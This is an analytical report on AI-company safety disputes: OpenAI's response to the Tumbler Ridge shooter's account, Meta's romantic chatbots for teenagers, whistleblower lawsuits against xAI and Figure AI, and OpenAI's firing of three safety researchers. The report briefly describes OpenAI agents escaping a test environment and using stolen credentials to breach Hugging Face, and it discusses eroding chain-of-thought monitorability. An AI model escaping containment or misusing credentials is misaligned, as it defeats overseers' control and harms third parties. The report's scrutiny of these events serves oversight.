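A frightening visit is only part of *F*. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against AI companies becoming "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". If users expect ChatGPT to report them, some will stop discussing violent thoughts with it, including people it might have directed to help. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, acknowledged the privacy problem but called OpenAI's decision a missed opportunity.

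Companies have much less to argue about when the law sets the threshold for reporting. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, so an investigator does not have to persuade management each time. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

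### OpenAI's changes and the lawsuits

After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI officials to Ottawa. The company promised him it would get better at detecting banned users who return, strengthen its rules for contacting the police and set up a direct contact point with Canadian law enforcement.

By April 2026 OpenAI was also applying its threshold differently. It still required an imminent and credible risk, but now described the criteria as flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI says it would refer Van Rootselaar's account if it appeared today, as some of its reviewers had wanted.

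OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 26 times its previous rate. The comparison is rough because OpenAI gave no breakdown, and the new figure may include kinds of cases that the old one excluded. OpenAI also hasn't said how many of the referrals were justified. It announced in the same October post that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and respond more cautiously after warning signs of violence.

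OpenAI is defending the original decision in court. On November 18 it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits brought by victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). One plaintiff, a victim's husband, had invoked the duty of California psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

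This is consistent with the new referral policy, because a company can choose to do something the law does not require. OpenAI also told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school, which is harder to reconcile with its statement in April that a dangerous user may never mention a target.

Outsiders may soon be able to read the conversations, which would help them judge how alarming the account looked in June 2025. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The logs won't include what the reviewers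 told management or what management replied.

As of December 5, 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI was liable. British Columbia's privacy commissioner was also investigating the company, mainly over how ChatGPT uses personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour. The commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September, and the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

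### Meta's romantic chatbots

Much more of Meta's internal argument is public, because New Mexico's attorney general obtained employees' emails and messages through a lawsuit over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026, the state released a filing based on them. It alleges that Meta, "driven by" its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused reasonable protections against sexually exploitative conversations between chatbots and children.

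Meta released the chatbots in early 2024. That January its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that a product that let adults create romantic characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these characters because they sexualise minors. Newsmax carried the Reuters report on these messages as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026).

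Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on this point. In February an employee wrote that Zuckerberg thought adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance. The employee also wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with "at least younger teens", which left the rule for older teenagers unclear.

On other points he apparently wanted fewer limits than staff had proposed. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted to present the policy around "choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed". For example, he thought adults should be free to have racier conversations. But in March two employees discussed romantic chatbots that Meta would allow under-18s to use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also called its approach to sexualised companions unwise and worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers'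 main use of them.

Leaders overruled staff most clearly on parental controls. One employee wrote in March 2024 that colleagues had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision".

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even the selected messages clearly showed Zuckerberg giving instructions that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic ones.

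Stone's description of those two instructions matches the February message, but he doesn't answer the complaint about parental controls. The evidence for that complaint is indirect, because the filing cites no message or memo by Zuckerberg and the employee was repeating what other leaders had said about his decision. Those leaders may have reported it accurately, or they may have used his name to end an argument.

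Headlines about the same messages varied. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) attributes a broad claim to the court filing, while Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* is closer to what the employees wrote.

Offering parental controls was also an easier decision than making a police referral, because Meta did not have to predict which teenager would come to harm. If a parent turned off a chatbot unnecessarily, the teenager would lose a feature and Meta some use of its product, but the parent could turn it back on the next day. *F* is therefore small in the earlier inequality, so even a modest risk would justify the control. Teenagers have some claim to privacy from their parents, but an off switch doesn't require a parent to read the teenager's conversations.

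The *Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots could hold sexual fantasy conversations with minors. It also reported that Zuckerberg had favoured looser restrictions, which Meta denied. That August, an internal Meta document became public. It contained hypothetical examples of acceptable chatbot behaviour, and its distinction between sensual and sexual content was unclear. Meta said these were just examples and removed them.

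In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico filing became public, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until new parental controls were ready. According to 24tv.ua's *Марк Цукерберг виступав проти захисту дітей у ШІ-чатботах*, Meta said that parents could already see whether their children were talking to AI on Instagram and that it had been working on further controls since October. October was about a year and a half after the employee wrote that leaders had refused them. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta and likened its social media platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

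### Recording a decision to reject a warning

Leaders have to reject some warnings, and a bad outcome doesn't prove that they were careless. Judging them fairly requires a record of what they knew at the time. OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns also needs that record to work well, because it involves checking whether the right people made the decision with enough information.

A useful record could fit on one page. It would name the person who made the decision, because "management" and "Mark decision" leave too much room for argument later. It would list the evidence that person saw and include the objection in the employee's own words, since a summary by the people who rejected it may weaken it. It would also give the rule applied and the reason for the decision. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the record would show whether a leader thought the threat wasn't credible or thought it was credible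 but not imminent. Someone who disagreed with the first judgment would need better evidence about the user, while the second would be a reason to reconsider the rule.

The record should also specify a date or event that will prompt leaders to reconsider the decision. For a banned account, the obvious event is the user's return, although OpenAI would have needed to notice Van Rootselaar's second account. Meta could have reconsidered once it had a few months of data on how teenagers used the chatbots, which would have tested Clegg's prediction.

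OpenAI reviews its decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. Its published procedures give no equivalent right to an employee who thinks the company should have called the police, so OpenAI depends on persistent staff to discover when it was too lenient with a user.

Company lawyers may prefer to write less down, because a plaintiff can obtain the record and quote the objection to a jury. Meta faced that risk even without a signed explanation from Zuckerberg, because New Mexico built its case from what his employees told each other he had decided.

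## xAI and Figure AI: engineers who say they were dismissed for safety complaints

A company can usually reject an employee's warning, as OpenAI and Meta did, without breaking the law, but firing the employee because of the warning is more likely to be illegal. Two engineers in California who lost their jobs within two weeks of each other in September 2025 have sued, claiming they were fired for raising safety concerns. Robert Gruendel was responsible for product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, and Devin Kim worked on the chatbot Grok at Elon Musk's xAI. Most of the public evidence in both cases comes from the engineers' lawyers.

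### Kim's warnings about Grok

On June 9, 2026, Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February, in a state court in Santa Clara County. SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public three days later. Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his account in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He built the software that its staff used to collect training data and evaluate models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba.

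Kim says he started complaining about safety that same month. After xAI released an image generator, he told Ba and the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, that safety work had too few resources. In January 2025 he warned Hendrycks that Grok might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons, and he says he raised similar concerns with Ba. In July he proposed strengthening tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. According to Kim, Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and later responded to safety warnings by saying "AI safety is useless."

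In June 2025, Kim and Hendrycks also began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. Kim says he told Ba that the model was biased. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express. Kim's lawyers blame clumsy instructions that xAI added, instead of retraining the model, to counter a supposed bias.

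His lawyers overstate the case when they write that Grok "proved Mr. Kim right". Kim had found that Grok's training led it to favour some racial groups over others. In both sides' explanations, the immediate cause of the July posts was something xAI had added or left in place on top of that training. The lawyers also cite the sexual deepfakes that Grok produced after he left, but none of the warnings they describe was about sexual images.

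After the July posts, Kim moved to the safety team full time. In August he wrote a report on discrimination by the model and sent it to xAI's legal department, and Ba received a copy. On Friday, September 12, Kim updated Musk on the project. According to Kim, Musk said he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba couldn't.

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and said they should go their "separate ways". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left the room. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back, but says he got no reply.

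### The case against Ba

Kim sued the two companies, but he blames Ba. His lawyers write that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba failed to follow those instructions. In *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*, Bellan (2026) found it interesting that the suit does not hold Musk responsible for the lack of safety.

Kim's most serious allegation about Ba is that he misrepresented aspects of Grok Code 1, a model xAI released in August 2025, to avoid testing that EU law required. Kim says Musk had to intervene. Ba had allegedly indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. The lawyers don't name the EU rule, describe the misrepresentation or explain how Kim learned of it, and they don't claim that Kim reported it to anyone. The allegation, if true, would show how Ba felt about safety tests, but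 it isn't one of the complaints for which Kim says xAI fired him.

The suit's description of Musk is also hard to reconcile with its other claims. Kim's lawyers say Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke", and they mention this goal while explaining the instructions that led to the "MechaHitler" posts. Musk may have wanted both thorough testing and a less "woke" model, but in that case Ba was not the only source of the pressure that produced those instructions.

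Kim doesn't have to prove that Musk approved of the dismissal, because a company is generally liable when a manager illegally fires someone. Ba left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto. Bellan asked him for comment, but no reply seems to be public. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court answer from either company and no ruling had been publicly reported.

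### Gruendel's impact tests

Gruendel sued Figure AI in federal court in Northern California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He had started work at the company in October 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarizes his allegations in detail.

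Gruendel says that in his first week he found that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks. Chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. In early 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote another plan and held a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and says he got no answer.

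In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. He says it moved at superhuman speed and struck with twenty times the force that causes pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He warned Adcock on Slack that the robot could cause severe permanent injuries, and says he again got no answer. He then told Edelberg that Figure needed to move staff away from the robots immediately.

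The tests are not public, so outsiders can't check his figures. A robot's strength also doesn't show how likely it is to hurt someone, since many factory robots could kill a person and companies put them behind barriers for that reason. Gruendel's workplace allegations therefore matter as much as the force measurement. He says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch gash in the steel door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds that staff allegedly worked close to the robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency stops. According to the suit, Figure had also removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

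Gruendel also complained about what Figure had told investors. He had prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective backers, and alleges that the company "gutted" it in the month it closed a large funding round, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* He warned executives that people could interpret this as fraud.

Figure fired him on September 2, 2025, citing a "change in business direction." After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Figure had not yet filed a response when Kalil wrote about the suit, and there seem to be no later reports of a counterclaim or ruling.

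### How an employee proves retaliation

Kim relies mainly on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, and the law firm DDG lists the same section first among Gruendel's legal grounds. The TFAIA took effect only after both dismissals. A claim under section 1102.5 goes through these steps:

1. **Protected complaint.** The employee told a superior, a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, or a public authority about something that they reasonably believed was illegal.
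2. **Knowledge.** The employer knew about the complaint, or believed that the employee had made one or might make one.
3. **Harm.** The employer dismissed the employee or otherwise damaged their job.
4. **Causal link.** The complaint contributed to the employer's decision, even if there were other reasons.
5. **The employer's reason.** If the employee proves the earlier steps, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without the complaint.

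At the last step, the employee usually tries to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. Typical evidence includes a recent good review, a reason that keeps changing, or milder treatment of colleagues with the same faults. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022) that employees suing under this section don't have to prove pretext, because the complaint can be one of several real reasons for the dismissal. Evidence of pretext still helps, because an employer with a good reason has little need to invent another.

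Kim also sues under section 98.6, which creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint. His August report and his September meeting with Musk both took place within the 90 days before his dismissal.

The table applies the five steps to his case.

| Step | What Kim alleges | What xAI has admitted | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
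| Protected complaint | Warnings about weapons and racial bias from December 2024, and a written report in August 2025 | Only that Grok made the July posts, for which it apologised | The wording of the warnings and the report |
| Knowledge | Ba heard several warnings and received the report | Nothing publicly | Whether Ba knew about the planned demonstration |
| Harm | Dismissal and the loss of unvested equity | Nothing publicly | The value of the equity |
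| Causal link | Ba fired him three days after he updated Musk, and just before the demonstration | Nothing publicly | Whether anyone else took part in the decision |
| Employer's reason | The project was "not working out", followed by reasons that kept changing | Nothing publicly | What the other reasons were, and whether xAI has records that support them |

### Where Kim's claim is strong and weak

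Section 1102.5 covers suspected violations of law, so Kim must show more than a belief that Grok was dangerous. His lawyers cite a federal law on spreading information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, but the part they cite applies when someone gives that information to a person knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent crime. A chatbot that would explain bomb-making to anyone is dangerous, but xAI might not know what a particular user intends. Kim needs only a reasonable belief that the law was being broken, and xAI will probably argue that his belief was too speculative.

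The complaints about bias seem easier to fit into the law, though one provision his lawyers quote is written as a principle, that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. His lawyers also argue that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased, which could violate California's consumer protection laws. The August report is probably his best evidence on this point. He sent it to the legal department, which suggests that he saw the bias as a possible legal problem before xAI fired him.

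xAI can't defeat the claim just by pointing out that Kim complained internally. California law protects reports to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate, as Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* explains. It also protects reports that are part of an employee's job. Ganz and Koch's warning that an employer might dismiss a safety researcher's report as assigned work is therefore less of a problem under this section.

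The timing helps Kim, but xAI has a reasonable reply. Ba had been hearing his complaints for about nine months, and xAI let him move to the safety team during that time. If Ba wanted to punish him for complaining, he could have done it before September. Kim can answer that his complaints had recently become harder to ignore, because he had put them in writing and taken them to Musk. The demonstration might have made them even harder to ignore, and California law also forbids firing someone to prevent a disclosure. His lawyers write that Ba "preempted" the demonstration, but they don't explain how Ba knew about it.

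The account of Ba's changing reasons needs more support. In their introduction, Kim's lawyers say that Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations" at the dismissal meeting. Their detailed account of that meeting includes no such accusations, and they place the changing reasons in a later argument between Ba and Hendrycks, which Hendrycks described to Kim by phone that night. Hendrycks would be a crucial witness, but xAI could question his neutrality because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before the suit. Messages from September 2025 would be more convincing than his memory.

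Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. That second motive doesn't defeat the retaliation claim if his complaints also contributed to the decision.

Gruendel has better public evidence of pretext. Figure gave two different explanations, and the second is hard to reconcile with how it had treated him. On July 29, the day after the impact test, a company vice president praised his "continued growth and impact" and gave him a raise of $10,000 a year. The same executive fired him five weeks later. Figure might say that "business direction" was a polite way to dismiss a weak employee, or that his work got worse in August. It could also say that he had been complaining since his first week and still got the raise, which suggests that the company tolerated complaints. He could reply that his most detailed warnings came after the raise.

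### How arbitration can keep the evidence private

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge or jury. Employers often require new hires to agree to arbitration, and US courts generally enforce these agreements. Both sides can still exchange documents and question witnesses, though often less than in court. The hearing is closed and there is no public case file. If Kim's case went to arbitration, his complaint would remain public, but outsiders might never see the August report or xAI's explanation for firing him.

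It isn't publicly known whether Kim signed an arbitration agreement, but at least one dispute at xAI has gone to arbitration. OpenAI (2025), defending itself against a lawsuit by xAI, said that a former xAI finance employee had left because he refused to tolerate unlawful activity there, and had made his claims in an arbitration demand. OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in making xAI look bad, but outsiders would have had little chance of hearing about the demand if another company hadn't mentioned it in open court.

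SpaceX tried to move another dismissal case into arbitration. In 2022 it fired eight engineers who had helped write an open letter criticising Musk's sexually charged posts. All eight had signed arbitration agreements. On November 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that their case could stay in open court, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right*. The majority relied on a 2022 law that lets employees avoid arbitration in sexual harassment cases. The dissenting judge warned that employees could now escape their agreements just by using "the magic words".

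An engineer who complains only about a dangerous model can't use that exception. Engineers who also allege harassment may be able to keep their other claims in court if those claims are closely related to the harassment. The American Association for Justice's *Holland-Thielen v. SpaceX* (2026) notes that the trial judge had allowed this for the SpaceX engineers because all their claims concerned the same conduct.

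Arbitration also makes it harder for one employee to benefit from another's victory. Proskauer's *O'Dell v. Aya Healthcare Servs., Inc* (2026) describes a case in which a judge refused to enforce hundreds of workers' arbitration agreements because arbitrators had ruled against the employer in a few colleagues' cases. The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision, saying that those rulings did not bind people who had not taken part. If an arbitrator found that an AI company had invented a reason to fire one engineer, the next engineer would probably have to prove the same thing again, perhaps without knowing about the first case. Employees who lose in arbitration also have little chance on appeal. *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration* (Berg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the same court turned down a former Tesla worker who had not met the "high bar" for overturning an award.

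Companies have some good reasons to prefer arbitration. It can be faster than a trial, and evidence about how xAI trains Grok or how Figure builds its robots could help competitors if made public. Employees may also prefer to keep accusations of poor performance out of the news. But a court can seal particular documents to protect trade secrets without hiding the rest of the dispute, as the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases did when she allowed narrow redactions to the chat logs.

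## OpenAI, October 2026: three safety researchers dismissed over information handling

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext. xAI has said almost nothing publicly about Devin Kim, whereas OpenAI has defended these dismissals several times. But OpenAI has never said publicly what information it accuses any of the three of mishandling.

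Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of a serious accident. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, examine the accident and made Korbak the main technical contact.

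### From a news story to three dismissals

OpenAI's investigation of the three began with a suspected leak about model design. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this "chain of thought" to check what a model is planning, and researchers call a model monitorable if such checks work. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that companies should keep their models monitorable. Wang was a co-author.

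In summer 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new architectures, or designs, for models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these architectures. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

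On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI started looking for the source within weeks. The *Wall Street Journal* described the search in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which Hindustan Times republished. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

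All three deny being the source of the article, and so does Greenblatt. OpenAI hasn't publicly accused them of it.

### What OpenAI told each of them

On October 8, the three published their side in an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two other OpenAI advisory groups. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answered the accusations they knew about.

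Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out. He said the only reason he heard was "the way I communicated with METR" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He also said that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak had messaged him on both Signal and OpenAI's Slack. In the letter, the three wrote that Korbak had made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies at the time.

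Korbak later told the *Journal* that OpenAI had objected to "unsanctioned channels", and he and Balesni both said that leaders had cited the disappearing messages. Korbak may not have counted this as a detail, but it means OpenAI did identify at least part of the conduct it objected to.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He had been working on a commitment by several companies to keep their models monitorable, which would have been hard to do without talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He also told the *Journal* that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt.

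OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not say what the problem was.

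The three had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board. They wrote that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's research leaders responded on October 9 that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the statement in Financial Express. They added that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

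OpenAI told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

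If so, the letter answers only some of the accusations. But as Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI hasn't said whether it ever told the three about the additional breach.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI tolerated criticism. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed a petition that summer to slow, or "pace", the development of the most advanced AI, and there are no reports that OpenAI punished the other signatories. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. But the three had done more than sign a petition. Balesni was trying to get OpenAI to give up a type of model design that could have been commercially valuable, and Korbak was pressing the company to let outsiders see more of its systems.

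### Talking to METR was part of the job

OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine the Hugging Face incident without learning how OpenAI built its models. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from evaluators. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access, and OpenAI then named him to the team working with METR.

This put Korbak in a difficult position. If an evaluator asked him why an agent's reasoning was hard to follow in some of the logs, an honest answer might require him to say something about the model's architecture, the secret OpenAI most wanted to protect. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and "internal policies were being developed in real time."

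OpenAI had reasons to be strict. AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. In a separate pilot that summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. Both had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Messages on a personal phone would have bypassed controls like these, even if they contained nothing secret.

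Anthropic gave its staff a clearer rule when it announced its own arrangement with METR in October. Under it, employees should share information with METR's embedded staff, except in certain categories such as model architectures. OpenAI has not published a comparable rule that applied to its staff during the summer.

### How to tell enforcement from pretext

Safety researchers handle confidential information every day, so a company that searches months of their messages will often find a real breach, whether or not the breach is its reason for wanting to fire them. Five kinds of evidence help distinguish fair enforcement from pretext.

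| Evidence | What suggests fair enforcement | What suggests pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Prior rule | A written rule already covered the conduct | The company made or tightened the rule afterwards |
| Equal treatment | Others who did the same thing got the same penalty | Only critics got it |
| Notice and a chance to respond | The company explained the accusation and considered the answer before deciding | The accusation was vague or came with the dismissal |
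| Timing | The investigation followed a suspected breach | The investigation followed a complaint |
| Proportion | The penalty matched the harm and intent | The company fired someone for a small or promptly reported mistake |

OpenAI's January 2026 policy already listed unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, but the dispute is over what Korbak and Balesni had permission to share, and how. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but nobody has published a rule that banned its use with evaluators. The three also appeal to the "working norms of the time", which is a weaker defence than showing that the written rules allowed their conduct, because staff may have routinely ignored those rules. In that case, OpenAI could be right that its policy was clear even if the three are right that they had behaved like everyone else.

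**Equal treatment.** Korbak told the *Journal* that people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice". If many OpenAI employees used them with outsiders and only these three lost their jobs, that would be strong evidence that the stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext. OpenAI questioned other people during the leak investigation, but it isn't publicly known what it found on their phones or whether it disciplined them. The most useful comparison would be with an employee who used Signal in the same way but had not campaigned about safety.

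**Notice and a chance to respond.** The three knew about the investigation at least a week before OpenAI fired them, and Balesni knew whom the investigators suspected. But they say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling, and OpenAI has not contradicted this. OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters private doesn't explain why it would withhold the details from the employees themselves. It may have been worried about a lawsuit. Mowshowitz suggests another reason: Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly in 2024 why it was firing him, and this made the company look worse.

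The article about Astra gave OpenAI a reason to start looking for a leak when it did. The three had been campaigning about the article's subject, so a leak investigation would have reached them early whether or not anyone wanted them gone. Korbak thinks OpenAI fired him for warning over several months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. OpenAI could reply that it gave him the METR role during those months, much as xAI could point out that it let Kim join its safety team. Wang's dismissal is harder to connect to the suspected leak, because the accusation she describes concerns an executive's inbox, not contact with an evaluator.

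If one of the three gave an outsider details of a secret architecture, dismissal would not be surprising, since Anthropic keeps such details even from METR. Disappearing messages are more ambiguous. They protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they destroy evidence that might clear or incriminate the sender. If using them was the only offence, OpenAI could have warned the researchers and banned disappearing messages, but it says that Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals. Wang describes the kind of good-faith mistake that OpenAI says it forgives, so either she has left out something important or OpenAI did not follow its own standard.

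### Fear among the remaining staff

Korbak says the three have heard from former colleagues who say they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the firings would discourage dissent.

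This evidence comes from people who no longer work at OpenAI, and two of them are parties to the dispute. Mowshowitz noticed that current employees had not commented publicly. They may have been afraid, or may not have known enough to take a side.

The dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers. Those who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so they may avoid useful ones too. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing a rule about outside contacts, which wouldn't require discussing anyone's employment.

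The letter included that request. Korbak and colleagues did not ask for their jobs back, but made three recommendations:

- keep the promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company
- preserve the ability to monitor advanced models, and stop developments that would reduce it further while safety depends on it
- support open discussion between OpenAI's researchers and outside safety groups, with clear rules for how they may work together.

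In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and suggested judging the company by how clear its rules on outside contacts turned out to be.

### Questions from Congress

Representative Greg Casar wrote, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," after the first report of the dismissals (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On October 29, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups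 or oversight bodies. The answers would help establish whether a rule already existed and whether OpenAI applied it equally.

The representatives also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings. No public information indicates that either employee was one of the three dismissed researchers.

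OpenAI's answers were due on November 13. As of early December, it seemed that OpenAI had not replied publicly, the SSC had not responded publicly to the open letter, and the three researchers had not sued. In mid-November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. He accused the company of having a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

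### The embedded assessors

On September 12, before the dismissals, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break this promise. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, so it did not abandon the plan or cut METR off.

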